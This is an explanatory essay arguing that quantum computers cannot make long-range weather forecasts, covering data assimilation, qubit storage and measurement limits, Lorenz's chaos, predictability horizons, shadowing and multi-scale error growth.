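# Why quantum computers cannot make long-range weather forecasts: chaos, predictability and the limits of quantum simulation

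## What does a weather forecast need from a computer, and what does a quantum computer offer?

Numerical weather prediction calculates future weather from measurements of the present atmosphere and the laws of physics. Weather services run these calculations on supercomputers several times a day. The most trusted models are rarely accurate beyond two weeks, according to *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026), which describes a model that may reach further. Quantum computers store and process information in the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. For certain problems they need far fewer steps than an ordinary, or "classical", computer. A popular claim is that quantum computers will forecast the weather much further ahead than anyone can today.

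In a typical example, *Forecasting the Weather Using Quantum Computers*, the quantum software company 1QBit anticipates earlier warnings of extreme weather and says the improvement is "set to become a reality in the not so distant future". Dickerson (2015), in *7 ways quantum computers will change the world*, put "really accurate weather forecasting" at the top of the list. Science on Stage's teaching page *Quantum Computing for Weather Prediction and Climate Modelling* describes the atmosphere as chaotic, so that tiny changes at the start lead to drastically different outcomes. It then presents quantum computers as a route to more accurate climate projections, without explaining how they would get around the chaos.

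Some of the news behind the claim describes narrower work. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the company Planette, whose AI forecasts extreme weather up to six months ahead, was working with NASA on "AI and quantum computing algorithms". The product uses ideas from quantum physics but needs no quantum hardware, according to North American Clean Energy's *Planette Selected by NASA to Develop the First Quantum-Inspired AI System*. People's Daily Online's *China's quantum technology goes from lab to life* (2026) reported that researchers in China had shown that quantum machine learning could beat large classical neural networks at certain forecasting tasks, including urban temperature and humidity. Better accuracy on a local task is not evidence that forecasts can reach further ahead.

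Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford with a doctorate in quantum gravity, doubts the plan to forecast weather and climate with quantum computers. He told Tech Monitor that there is "an awful long way to go" before anyone could do it in practice. Tennie and Palmer (2022) trace their paper, *Quantum Computers for Weather and Climate Prediction*, to a colleague's remark that meteorologists could start using these machines as soon as someone wrote a quantum compiler for Fortran, the language of many weather models. The remark wrongly implies that a quantum computer is just a faster supercomputer.

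### From observations to a forecast

Forecasting at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has four steps: observing the atmosphere, estimating its current state, calculating how it will change, and repeating that calculation from slightly different starting points.

ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues' *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The satellite instruments record radiation, from which forecasters have to infer the temperature and humidity of the air below.

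The calculation needs the *state* of the atmosphere, a full list of the numbers (wind, temperature, pressure, moisture and so on) that describe the air everywhere at one moment. Measurements alone are much less complete. A computer cannot hold a value for every point in space, so it holds values on a grid. ECMWF's grid points lie about 9 km apart. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, counts 6,599,680 columns of air, and the model divides each into 137 levels. That makes 904 million points, the figure in ECMWF's *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*. ECMWF's history *Fifty years of Earth system modelling* gives a total of 452 billion values for a set of 51 simultaneous forecasts, which is about 8.9 billion per forecast, or roughly ten quantities per grid point.

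The model has about 150 unknown values for each of the 60 million usable observations made in a day, so the observations alone cannot determine the state of the atmosphere. Data assimilation fills the gap by combining them with an earlier forecast. ECMWF starts from a short-range forecast, which already has a value for every point, and adjusts it to fit observations from different places and times while respecting the physical laws that govern air, ocean, land and ice. The result is the best available estimate of the *initial condition*, the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts, but it still has errors, which vary from place to place.

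Next the computer moves this state forward. The governing equations are the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves, together with equations for heat and energy. They are *deterministic*: a given state has exactly one future, with no element of chance. In the simplest scheme the computer works out how fast each number is changing and takes a short step,

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · f(x(t)),

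where x is the list of all the values, Δt is the length of the step and f stands for the equations. It then repeats the procedure from the new state until it reaches the date it wants. Operational models use more refined schemes, and they approximate processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence and the formation of clouds.

The equations also contain *nonlinear* terms, in which variables multiply one another. Wind carries heat and moisture, and also its own momentum, so the rate of change of the wind u includes a term of the form u · ∂u/∂x, the wind multiplied by its own slope. If the wind doubles everywhere, this term quadruples. If the equations were linear, a forecaster could calculate separately how two disturbances evolve and add the results. The nonlinear terms prevent this, because each disturbance changes the wind that carries the other.

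Because the initial condition is uncertain, a single forecast looks more precise than it is. ECMWF therefore runs an *ensemble* of 51 forecasts. One starts from the best estimate of the initial condition, and the other 50 make small changes to that estimate and to the model. Forecasters can be confident where the forecasts agree, and can use the spread to estimate probabilities where they differ. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* defines the medium range, which these forecasts cover, as day 0 to day 15.

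Machine learning has changed the third step. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that a second ensemble of 51 forecasts, from a machine-learned model called AIFS, became operational. Such a model learns from past weather data how weather develops, and it needs far less computing power to run than a physical model. It still depends on good observations. ECMWF is also exploring a system that forecasts directly from observations.

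Forecasters judge their forecasts against *climatology*, the long-run statistics of the weather at a given place and season. Climatology lets anyone predict an average January day for next January. On one of ECMWF's scores, a perfect forecast earns 100% and a forecast no better than long-term averages earns 0%. ECMWF treats 25% as the threshold for a useful forecast. A forecast can look detailed and realistic and still score zero. Modigliani and colleagues explain that without data assimilation to keep the model close to the real atmosphere, the skill of ECMWF's forecasts would soon fall to about the level of climatology.

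### What a quantum computer stores

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit*, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has a state described by two numbers called *amplitudes*, one for 0 and one for 1. Physicists write it

|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The amplitudes can be negative or complex. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each added qubit doubles the count, so n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes.

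*Amplitude encoding* uses this growth to store N numbers in the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits. Suppose the winds at four grid points are 3, 1, 1 and 5 metres per second. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, but the squares of these speeds add up to 36, so the programmer divides each speed by 6 to get amplitudes of 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 5/6. Two qubits now hold the relative speeds of the four winds, and the programmer records the factor of 6 separately.

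Tennie and Palmer apply the same arithmetic to a weather model with a billion variables and arrive at 30 qubits. The 8.9 billion values of a current ECMWF forecast would fit into 34 qubits, and all 452 billion values of the ensemble into 39. Machines that large already exist, and Cecile, van Hülst and colleagues mention a 98-qubit trapped-ion processor in *Quantum Algorithms for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2026). They also caution that compact storage does not by itself make the whole calculation faster. The computer must also prepare the state, apply the equations to it and extract a useful result, which present hardware cannot do for realistic turbulent flows.

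Quantum storage differs most from computer memory when the result is read out, because amplitudes cannot be read directly. A *measurement* of the qubits returns a single random string of 0s and 1s, and the probability of each string is the squared size of its amplitude. In the example above, the outcome "fourth grid point" has probability 25/36, or about 69%. This outcome identifies a grid point but does not give the wind speed there. The measurement also destroys the original state, leaving the qubits in the state that matches the outcome. To estimate the four winds, an operator therefore has to prepare and measure the state many times and count how often each grid point appears. Each run of a 30-qubit machine yields only 30 bits, regardless of how many numbers were loaded into it.

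Between preparation and measurement, an ideal quantum computer changes the state through what physicists call *unitary* evolution. This evolution is linear, meaning that if the machine turns state A into A′ and state B into B′, it turns any weighted sum of A and B into the same weighted sum of A′ and B′. It also preserves the *overlap* between states, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how alike two quantum states are, with 1 for identical states. To calculate the overlap of states with real amplitudes, one multiplies the matching amplitudes, adds the products and ignores the sign of the total.

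Changing the first of the four winds from 3 to 3.1 metres per second, a plausible measuring error, produces an encoded state whose overlap with the original is 0.9999. Given one of the two states at random, the best possible single measurement identifies it correctly about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. If the computer applies the same unitary evolution to both states, their overlap stays at 0.9999 however long the computer runs.

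In the atmosphere, two nearly identical states drift apart, and friction drains energy from the motion. Quantum computing relies on linearity and unitarity, but the physics of fluids generally has neither. *The foundational value of quantum computing for classical fluids* (Succi, Sanavio and Love, 2025) centres its analysis on this mismatch. Programmers can work around both obstacles, for example by adding variables and qubits, but doing so makes the computation more demanding.

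Preservation of overlap also means that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, a restriction that ordinary computing doesn't have. If a machine could duplicate any state it received, it would turn two states with overlap c into two pairs with overlap c × c. But unitary evolution leaves the overlap at c, so c must equal c², which is true only if c is 0 or 1. The machine therefore fails for any two states that are similar but not identical, as encoded weather patterns usually are.

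A forecaster using a classical computer can save the simulated atmosphere for day five, print a map from it and carry on to day six. On a quantum computer, measuring the day-five state destroys it, and the state cannot be duplicated beforehand. The forecaster therefore has to go back to the known starting data, prepare further *copies* (separate instances of the same initial quantum state) and run each one forward from day zero.

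### Why the machine does not try every answer at once

Popular accounts of quantum computing often leave out measurement. Dickerson's article, for example, repeats an analogy from Eric Ladizinsky, a co-founder of the quantum computing company D-Wave, in which you have five minutes to find an "X" written in one of the 50 million books in the Library of Congress. A classical computer is like you searching the books one at a time, while a quantum computer is like you split into 50 million copies, each searching one book in a parallel reality.

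In one of those realities somebody finds the X, but the picture provides no way for us to learn where. A quantum state can give every book an amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, a measurement returns one book at random, and the chance that it is the right one is 1 in 50 million, the same as picking a book at random from the shelves. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, Scott Aaronson calls the idea of trying all solutions in parallel the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing on the subject.

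A quantum algorithm can exploit *interference*. Because amplitudes can be negative, two routes to the same outcome can cancel, as 1/2 and −1/2 do, or reinforce each other. A good algorithm makes the routes to wrong answers cancel and those to right answers add up before anyone measures. Román Orús, chief scientific officer of the company Multiverse Computing, told Tech Monitor in reply to Palmer that Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, amplifies the interesting outcomes in this way, so the size of the space of possibilities is not a problem for it. Orús is right, but the method works because factoring has a mathematical structure that the algorithm can use and an answer short enough to read out. Searching an unordered library offers much less structure to use. The best quantum method there needs on the order of the square root of 50 million look-ups, about 7,000, which is a large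 saving but still far more than one.

The library is a poor model of forecasting in any case, because the correct future is not marked among the possible ones. Ray Johnson of the quantum company QxBranch told Dickerson that a weather pattern can develop in too many ways, and the article's remedy is a machine that analyses all the data at once. But the equations give one future for each starting state. Many futures remain open because many starting states fit the observations, and the calculation cannot show which of those states is the real one.

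### Speed in N and speed in T

Computer scientists describe a calculation's running time by how it grows with the size of the problem. For a forecast, that size depends on N, the number of variables in the state, and T, the length of the forecast. An ordinary simulation updates every variable at every step, so its running time grows roughly as N × T.

A finer grid usually requires shorter time steps. Halving the grid spacing in all three directions multiplies the number of points by eight and doubles the number of steps, so the computer does sixteen times the work. On a given grid, a forecast twice as long takes only twice the computing time.

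Amplitude encoding suggests running times that depend on log N instead of N. This would allow far more detail, but it does not determine how the running time depends on T. The table compares three ways a running time could grow, starting from a ten-day forecast with 8.9 billion variables.

| Running time grows as | With 1,000 times as many variables | With a 20-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| N × T | 1,000 times longer | 2 times longer |
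| log N × T | 1.3 times longer | 2 times longer |
| log N × 2ᵀ (T in days) | 1.3 times longer | 1,024 times longer |

An algorithm described by the bottom row would have an exponential speedup in N but would still be useless for long forecasts.

Succi and colleagues estimate that simulating the global atmosphere down to its smallest swirls would take a classical computer 10²⁷ grid points, a billion time steps and roughly 10⁴⁰ arithmetic operations, which is out of reach for any foreseeable machine. Their quantum scheme would store the same problem in about 180 qubits. But its method for handling friction succeeds only with some probability p at each step, so the chance of completing T steps in a row is pᵀ. With current methods p is about 1 in 10,000, so even a 1,000-step simulation of water running from a kitchen tap would succeed with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. This low chance of success, which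 they estimate without considering chaos, cancels the benefit of needing so few qubits. They conclude that a useful version must cover the whole period in a few very long steps, ideally one, and they leave open whether anyone can build it.

### Three separate limits

A forecast can fail because there is too little information about the atmosphere's initial state, because the computer isn't powerful enough, or because data can't move into and out of it fast enough. The popular claim that quantum computers could make long-range forecasts conflates these limits, but a computer that removes one may leave the others in place.

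The more careful projects address computing power. The Open Quantum Institute, hosted by CERN, lists a proposal by ECMWF, the World Meteorological Organization, the University of Oxford and the company planqc. According to the institute's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, leading global models have grid spacings of 10 to 100 km, too coarse to represent some of the relevant physics, and quantum or quantum-inspired methods might speed up the calculation. The goal is to make forecasts more reliable, and the proposal does not promise to extend their range. Peter Dueben, who coordinated machine learning at ECMWF, was more reserved in TU Delft's *Weather Forecasting*, saying that quantum computing is "very promising, but we don't know how to use it yet".

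Palmer's main objection is that a quantum computer outputs too little data for a weather map. A map of the United Kingdom contains millions of bits of information, but measuring a few dozen qubits yields only a few dozen bits per run. Palmer would still object even if the computer solved the equations instantly and without error. The objection is much weaker for someone who needs only one number, such as the probability of a flood in one town.

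A forecast also needs observations of the atmosphere's starting state, and no processor can supply observations that nobody made. More computing power can help forecasters get more out of the observations they have, and a finer grid removes some of the model's errors. But the initial conditions still contain errors, which grow exponentially in a chaotic atmosphere. Today's computers can already simulate the weather far ahead, and ECMWF runs ensembles for a season and, in some cases, for a year or more. By then, the errors have grown so much that the simulated weather on a particular day no longer corresponds to the real weather.

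## Why does a perfect computer still fail to predict a chaotic system?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the exact state of the world, and can analyse all of it. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such a being, now called Laplace's demon. The demon needs correct laws, a complete and exact initial condition, and unlimited power to calculate, but a perfect computer supplies only the last of these.

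Determinism is a property of the laws alone, but *predictability* also depends on what a forecaster can find out about the state. Laplace's demon knows the state exactly, so determinism is enough for it to predict the future. Human forecasters must also assume that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. Scientists left this assumption unstated until the 19th century, according to *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013). It had worked well for planets and comets, but in the late 1880s Henri Poincaré found that it could fail for just three bodies moving under gravity, where small differences at the start could produce very large ones later. Many of his contemporaries dismissed such cases as oddities.

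### Lorenz's restarted run

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran into the same effect by accident around 1960. He had programmed a small computer, a Royal McBee LGP-30, to simulate a toy atmosphere of 12 variables so that he could test whether the linear forecasting methods of the day could predict weather that never repeated itself. To look more closely at one stretch of a run, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones.

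Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube when his two printouts diverged, but the computer had worked correctly. It calculated with more digits than it printed, and Lorenz had typed in the printed values, which he had rounded to three decimals to save space. In the account that Motter and Campbell reprint, he describes how the printouts agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several, then in the place before that. The differences doubled about every four days, and all resemblance disappeared in the second month. Rounding to three decimals changes a number by at most 0.0005, but eleven doublings, which take about 44 days, turn 0.0005 into about 1.

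Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that behave this way. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, presented a system of three variables, cut down from Barry Saltzman's equations for a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x measures how strongly the fluid circulates, y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The products xz and xy are the nonlinear terms, and nothing in the equations is random.

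The LGP-30 took about a second to compute each time step of 0.01. The simulated fluid started close to rest, overturned once, and then oscillated, with swings that grew slowly for some 1,600 steps. After that it began to reverse its circulation at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after several. Plotted with x, y and z as coordinates, the solution circles one of two centres for a while, crosses over to circle the other, and never retraces its path. Solutions from quite different starting points soon converge on the same thin, two-winged shape. This shape is the system's *attractor*, the set of states it moves among in the long run.

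Lorenz showed that irregularity and sensitivity go together, with an argument that applies well beyond these three equations. A system that stays within fixed bounds must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then follow its old path and repeat itself. A bounded system that keeps moving without repeating must therefore drive nearby states apart. Lorenz concluded that, for the atmosphere, this makes prediction of the distant future "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly".

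A second argument supports the words "by any method", and it doesn't require the atmosphere to be deterministic. Suppose the recorded weather on two dates was the same, to within observational error, but developed differently afterwards. A forecaster would have started from the same data on both dates, so no method could have produced the right forecast both times, whether it ran on paper, a supercomputer or qubits. Lorenz wrote that the limit for the real atmosphere could be "a few days or a few centuries" ahead.

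### Using up the digits

Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in z almost determines the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1, under which a small error ε grows to 2ᵏε after k peaks. A closely related rule, the *doubling map*, is simple enough to work by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result, so 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4.

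The effect is easiest to see in binary notation, where the digits after the point count halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal notation. Dropping the whole part then deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Starting from 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, the steps are

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0,

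or 11/16, 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 0 in ordinary fractions. Each step uses up one digit.

Suppose we want to forecast only whether the number will lie in the lower or upper half of the interval. The first binary digit is 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. After n steps, the first digit is the one that was originally in place n + 1, so a measurement that supplies 50 digits gives correct forecasts up to step 49. At step 50, no measured digits remain, and every value between 0 and 1 is compatible with the measurement. The first 50 digits give no information about the 51st, so no calculation can recover it.

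The computer makes no arithmetic errors in this example, because it can shift binary digits exactly. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, tracked all 1,065,353,217 numbers from 0 to 1 that the standard 32-bit format can hold. All of them reached zero within 149 doublings. The smallest positive number, 2⁻¹⁴⁹, took the longest because it begins with a long row of zeros. Almost every real number between 0 and 1 would instead keep moving around the whole interval forever. The computer followed the rule perfectly, but it stored only finitely many digits of each number, and repeated doubling shifted them all out.

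### The horizon formula

In most chaotic systems errors grow faster in some states than in others, so mathematicians work with an average rate. If two states start a very small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and it is positive in a chaotic system. Setting e^(λt) equal to 2 gives the *doubling time*, t = ln 2 / λ. For the doubling map, λ is ln 2 per step. For Lorenz's three equations, λ is about 0.906, the value used by Schötz and Boers (2025) in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, so errors double in about 0.77 time units. One loop around the attractor takes about 0.7 time units, so an error nearly doubles with every loop, which agrees well with the rule that Lorenz read off from the peaks.

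Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ. The forecast becomes useless at the time T when the error reaches that size, δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the *predictability horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

For the doubling map with 50 known digits, δ₀ is 2⁻⁵⁰ and Δ is 1, and the formula returns 50 steps, as it should.

The formula does not include the computer's speed. The system determines λ, the user of the forecast chooses the acceptable error Δ, and the measurements determine the initial error δ₀. Better measurements help, but the gain is small because δ₀ is inside a logarithm. If errors doubled every two days, for example, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or 20 days.

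| Initial error smaller by a factor of | Forecast reaches further by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days |
| 10 | 6.6 days |
| 1,000 | 20 days |
| 1,000,000 | 40 days |
| 10⁵⁵ | 1 year |

Extending the forecast by another 20 days requires reducing the initial error by another factor of a thousand. Tolerating twice as much error in the forecast extends it by only two days.

The formula is a rough guide that applies only while the error is small, since two states cannot be further apart than the attractor is wide. Because λ is an average, a particular forecast may last much longer or fail much sooner. In *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?*, Khovanov (2026) started 1,000 simulations of Lorenz's system from one identical state and disturbed each with weak random noise. The simulations stayed close together until they reached the region where the flow divides between the two wings,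 then scattered abruptly, so the horizon in such a system depends on where the forecast starts.

If errors always grew at a single fixed rate λ, ever better measurements could in principle extend the forecast horizon without limit. According to the University of Oxford's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?*, better measurements help less in the atmosphere because errors grow faster at smaller scales.

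### Which errors would a better computer remove?

Three kinds of error can make a forecast wrong. *Initial error* is the difference between the estimated and the true initial condition. *Model error* is the difference between the equations the computer solves and how the atmosphere behaves. *Rounding error* arises because the computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number.

An exact computer would eliminate rounding error. A faster one would reduce the part of the model error that comes from coarse grids and long time steps. The rest of the model error comes from physics that scientists have not described correctly, such as the physics of clouds, and it would remain even if a computer solved the model's equations exactly. The error in the initial conditions would also remain almost as large.

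Chaos amplifies errors in the equations much as it amplifies errors in the starting values. Khovanov shows this by solving Lorenz's equations with 1,000 slightly different numerical methods, all standard and equally accurate, using the same starting state and a time step of 0.001. The runs looked the same until about t = 12.7, then spread over the whole attractor. Sensitivity to the starting state is popularly called the "butterfly effect", and some philosophers of science call sensitivity to the form of the model the "hawkmoth effect".

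The size of the errors matters more than their number. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 decimal digits. If errors double every two days, a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ takes about 106 days to reach full size, while an initial error of 1% takes only 13. New rounding errors arise at every step, but they have less time to grow than those made on the first day. With a 1% initial error, the forecast would therefore still fail on about day 13 even if the computer made no rounding errors.

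Ah-Weng and Coveney note that weather prediction already uses some single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits. That would be a strange choice if rounding set the limit on forecasts. They are concerned instead with long-run statistics, which low precision can damage. For the *logistic map*, another one-line chaotic rule, they found that after only 100 steps in single precision, more than 99.9% of the possible values had become unreachable.

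### Following chaos with 4,000 digits

Computers can calculate how a chaotic system evolves. If we declare the starting values to be exact, the initial error is zero, and the only remaining errors come from rounding and finite time steps. With enough computation, both can be made as small as we like.

Simulations of a chaotic system in ordinary computer arithmetic are reliable only for a short time. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, cite a comparison of 29 standard methods for solving Lorenz's equations. The results agreed only up to about t = 17 in single precision and t = 35 in double precision. The horizon formula predicts about 18 and 41 for these formats, which have 24 and 53 binary digits.

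Shijun Liao had already reached t = 1,000 in a run that carried 800 decimal digits and took about a month. He and Pengfei Wang then used 4,180 digits and a very accurate stepping formula, a Taylor series of order 3,500. Their program ran for nine days on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. It followed the solution from x = −15.8, y = −17.48, z = 35.64 to t = 10,000, or roughly 14,000 loops around the attractor. Over that time an error grows by a factor of about 10³⁹⁰⁰. A second run with 4,515 digits confirmed the result.

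Hristov, Hristova and colleagues (2021), in *On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories*, recalculated the solution with steps of varying length and extended it to t = 11,000. They needed 4,566 digits, 256 processor cores and just under ten days. They also measured how far a run can go with K decimal digits and found

T = 2.55K − 81.

Each extra digit extends the forecast by 2.55 time units. The horizon formula gives almost the same figure, since reducing the error tenfold adds ln 10 / 0.906 = 2.54 time units. The number of digits needed therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast.

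The time a classical computer needs grows faster than that, but chaos alone does not make it grow exponentially if the starting values are exact. A longer run needs more steps, more terms in the series and more digits in every number, all roughly in proportion to T, and the work per step rises with the square of the number of terms. Doubling T therefore multiplies the work by roughly 16 to 32, depending on how the computer multiplies long numbers. The time also depends heavily on the method. Liao and Wang quote an estimate that a standard fourth-order method would take about 10¹⁶⁰ years to reach t = 1,000, whereas a high-order Taylor series reached t = 2,500 in 30 hours. Lorenz's system has only three variables, though, and nobody could carry thousands of digits for each of the billions of variables in a weather model.

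Such values are difficult to obtain, because predicting the system up to t = 10,000 requires knowing the initial condition to about 4,000 digits. Liao and Wang tested the effect of a small error by comparing the original solution with two others, in which the starting value of z was raised or lowered by 10⁻²⁰. This is a smaller relative change than the random thermal fluctuations in a large volume of air. They computed with 1,000 digits, so numerical error played no role. The three solutions agreed up to t = 51 and then separated, which matches the horizon formula's prediction of 20 × 2.54, or about 51, time units for 20 decimal digits.

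Machine learning has the same limit. Schötz and Boers built a program that learns a chaotic system from past data, without its equations. They measure how long its predictions stay accurate in *Lyapunov times*, units of 1/λ in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Earlier learning methods had predicted Lorenz's system for at most 13 Lyapunov times. The new program reached 36 with data in the usual 64-bit format, and 105 with 512-bit data. The 64-bit format is accurate to about one part in 2⁵², and an error takes about 36 Lyapunov times to grow by a factor of 2⁵².

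All of those data were free of noise. When Schötz and Boers degraded them, the program matched a conventional solver that knew the equations and started from the same degraded values. They conclude that chaotic systems are in principle predictable over arbitrarily long times, given enough sufficiently precise measurements and enough numerical precision. That is correct for the systems they studied, but each further ten Lyapunov times requires a starting state about 22,000 times more accurate.

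### Shadowing

One reasonable mathematical objection comes from theorems showing that many long simulations stay close to an exact solution, even though chaos magnifies every rounding error. An exact trajectory *shadows* a computed one if it starts from a slightly different initial condition and stays close to it. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), computed solutions that are accurate at each step generally have such a shadow for a long time.

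In *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987) proved that a true trajectory of the logistic map stays within 10⁻⁸ of one computed run for ten million steps.

But the shadowing trajectory starts from a different point than the simulation. Silva (2016), in *Does the shadowing property hold for modern computers?*, found that a modern computer's simulation of the logistic map was wrong by more than 10⁻⁸ in fewer than 100 steps. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the computed values stay close to *some* true trajectory for millions of steps, but almost immediately leave the one that starts from the stated initial condition. As Khovanov puts it, shadowing establishes the result as a trajectory of the system but not as the solution of the problem posed.

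Motter and Campbell point out that Lorenz's run from rounded numbers was just as representative of his model's behaviour as the original run. True trajectories shadow both runs for a time. But by the second month the runs showed different weather for the same day, so at least one of them was useless as a forecast for that day. In the doubling map, the computed path is itself an exact trajectory, with no arithmetic error, yet after step 50 it is unrelated to the number the forecaster measured. A weather forecast has to follow the one trajectory that starts from the actual state of the air, and a shadowing theorem gives no way of finding it.

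Shadowing is more useful for calculating long-run averages, for which any typical trajectory will do. But the guarantee that a shadow lasts for ever applies to *hyperbolic* systems, where the directions in which errors grow stay separate everywhere from those in which they shrink. Models of real systems rarely have this property, and without it the shadow may last only a limited time.

A shadowing trajectory can also be atypical. In the doubling map, a trajectory that starts at zero stays there forever. It obeys the map's rule, but trajectories from almost all other starting numbers behave very differently. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, constructed chaotic maps, closely related to Lorenz's rule for the peaks, in which the shadowing trajectory almost surely has the wrong long-run statistics. They suggest that simulations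 of turbulence and climate could go wrong in the same way. These examples are simple one-dimensional maps. They show that shadowing alone doesn't guarantee that a simulated climate has the right statistics, but they don't show that any particular climate model is wrong. The evidence for Lorenz's own attractor is reassuring. Khovanov reports that weak noise changes its long-run statistics very little, although the noise soon makes the position of any single trajectory unpredictable.

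## How far ahead can the weather be predicted, even in principle?

Forecasts of Lorenz's three-variable system can be extended indefinitely, because each extra digit in the starting values adds the same amount of time. The atmosphere is different because it contains motions of every size, from weather systems thousands of kilometres across to gusts a few centimetres wide, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. Most estimates put the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at roughly two weeks, even with almost perfect measurements. Two researchers challenged that figure with a machine-learning model whose simulations stayed close to the real weather for about four weeks, but they now doubt their own interpretation of the result.

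### How small errors reach large weather systems

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that two states of a fluid with swirls of many sizes, differing only by a small observing error, will become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the real butterfly effect. Lorenz's famous question about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas was the title of a 1972 talk about his 1969 work. His three equations of 1963 cannot be used to answer that question, because they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

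Lorenz noted in the talk that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside those systems double faster, and errors in the turbulent eddies below the clouds double faster still. The nonlinear terms of the equations connect these scales. An eddy misplaced in the forecast changes the cloud above it, the cloud releases its heat in the wrong place, and eventually the predicted low-pressure system goes off course. Even a forecast that started from perfect observations of the large system would therefore eventually fail.

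Palmer gives a simple example. Suppose the observations are perfect, but the model treats the air inside each grid box as uniform, and its forecasts are good for seven days. A bigger computer then halves the width of the boxes, which confines the errors to smaller motions at the start. If errors in those motions double twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. After infinitely many halvings, the forecast reaches

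7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Unlike the horizon of the 1963 system, this one approaches but never exceeds 14 days as the initial error shrinks. Only an error of exactly zero would remove the limit, since the equations are still deterministic. Physicists call this kind of jump between "extremely small" and "zero" a *singular limit*. Palmer gives another example, from the physicist Michael Berry. The smaller the piece of maggot left in an apple after a bite, the more of it you have eaten, but if you find none, there may never have been a maggot. When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations have this property.

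### What unlimited resolution would buy

Palmer's factor of one half keeps the arithmetic easy, but turbulence theory supplies a factor of its own. In turbulent air, large swirls break up into smaller ones and pass their energy down until friction turns it into heat. Let ε be the rate at which each kilogram of air passes energy down, called the dissipation rate. The only speed one can form from ε and the size ℓ of a swirl is

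u ≈ (εℓ)^(1/3).

The *eddy turnover time*, the time a swirl takes to change substantially, is its size divided by this speed:

τ ≈ ℓ/u = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

With a dissipation rate of 10⁻⁴ m²/s³, a swirl 10 km across moves at 1 metre per second and turns over in 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Halving the size of a swirl multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

Suppose that an error which has already spoiled the swirls of one size spoils those twice as large within one turnover time of the larger swirls. A forecaster who starts with every swirl of 10 km or less wrong could then gain time by learning about smaller and smaller swirls:

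| Smallest swirls known exactly | Time gained by this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 5 km | 1.7 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 2.5 km | 1.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1.25 km | 0.7 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Every size | 1.2 hours for all remaining steps | 7.5 hours |

The total is finite because the gains form a geometric series, whose sum is the first term divided by 1 − 0.63. Under this law, refining the resolution without limit below 10 km would extend the forecast by less than eight hours.

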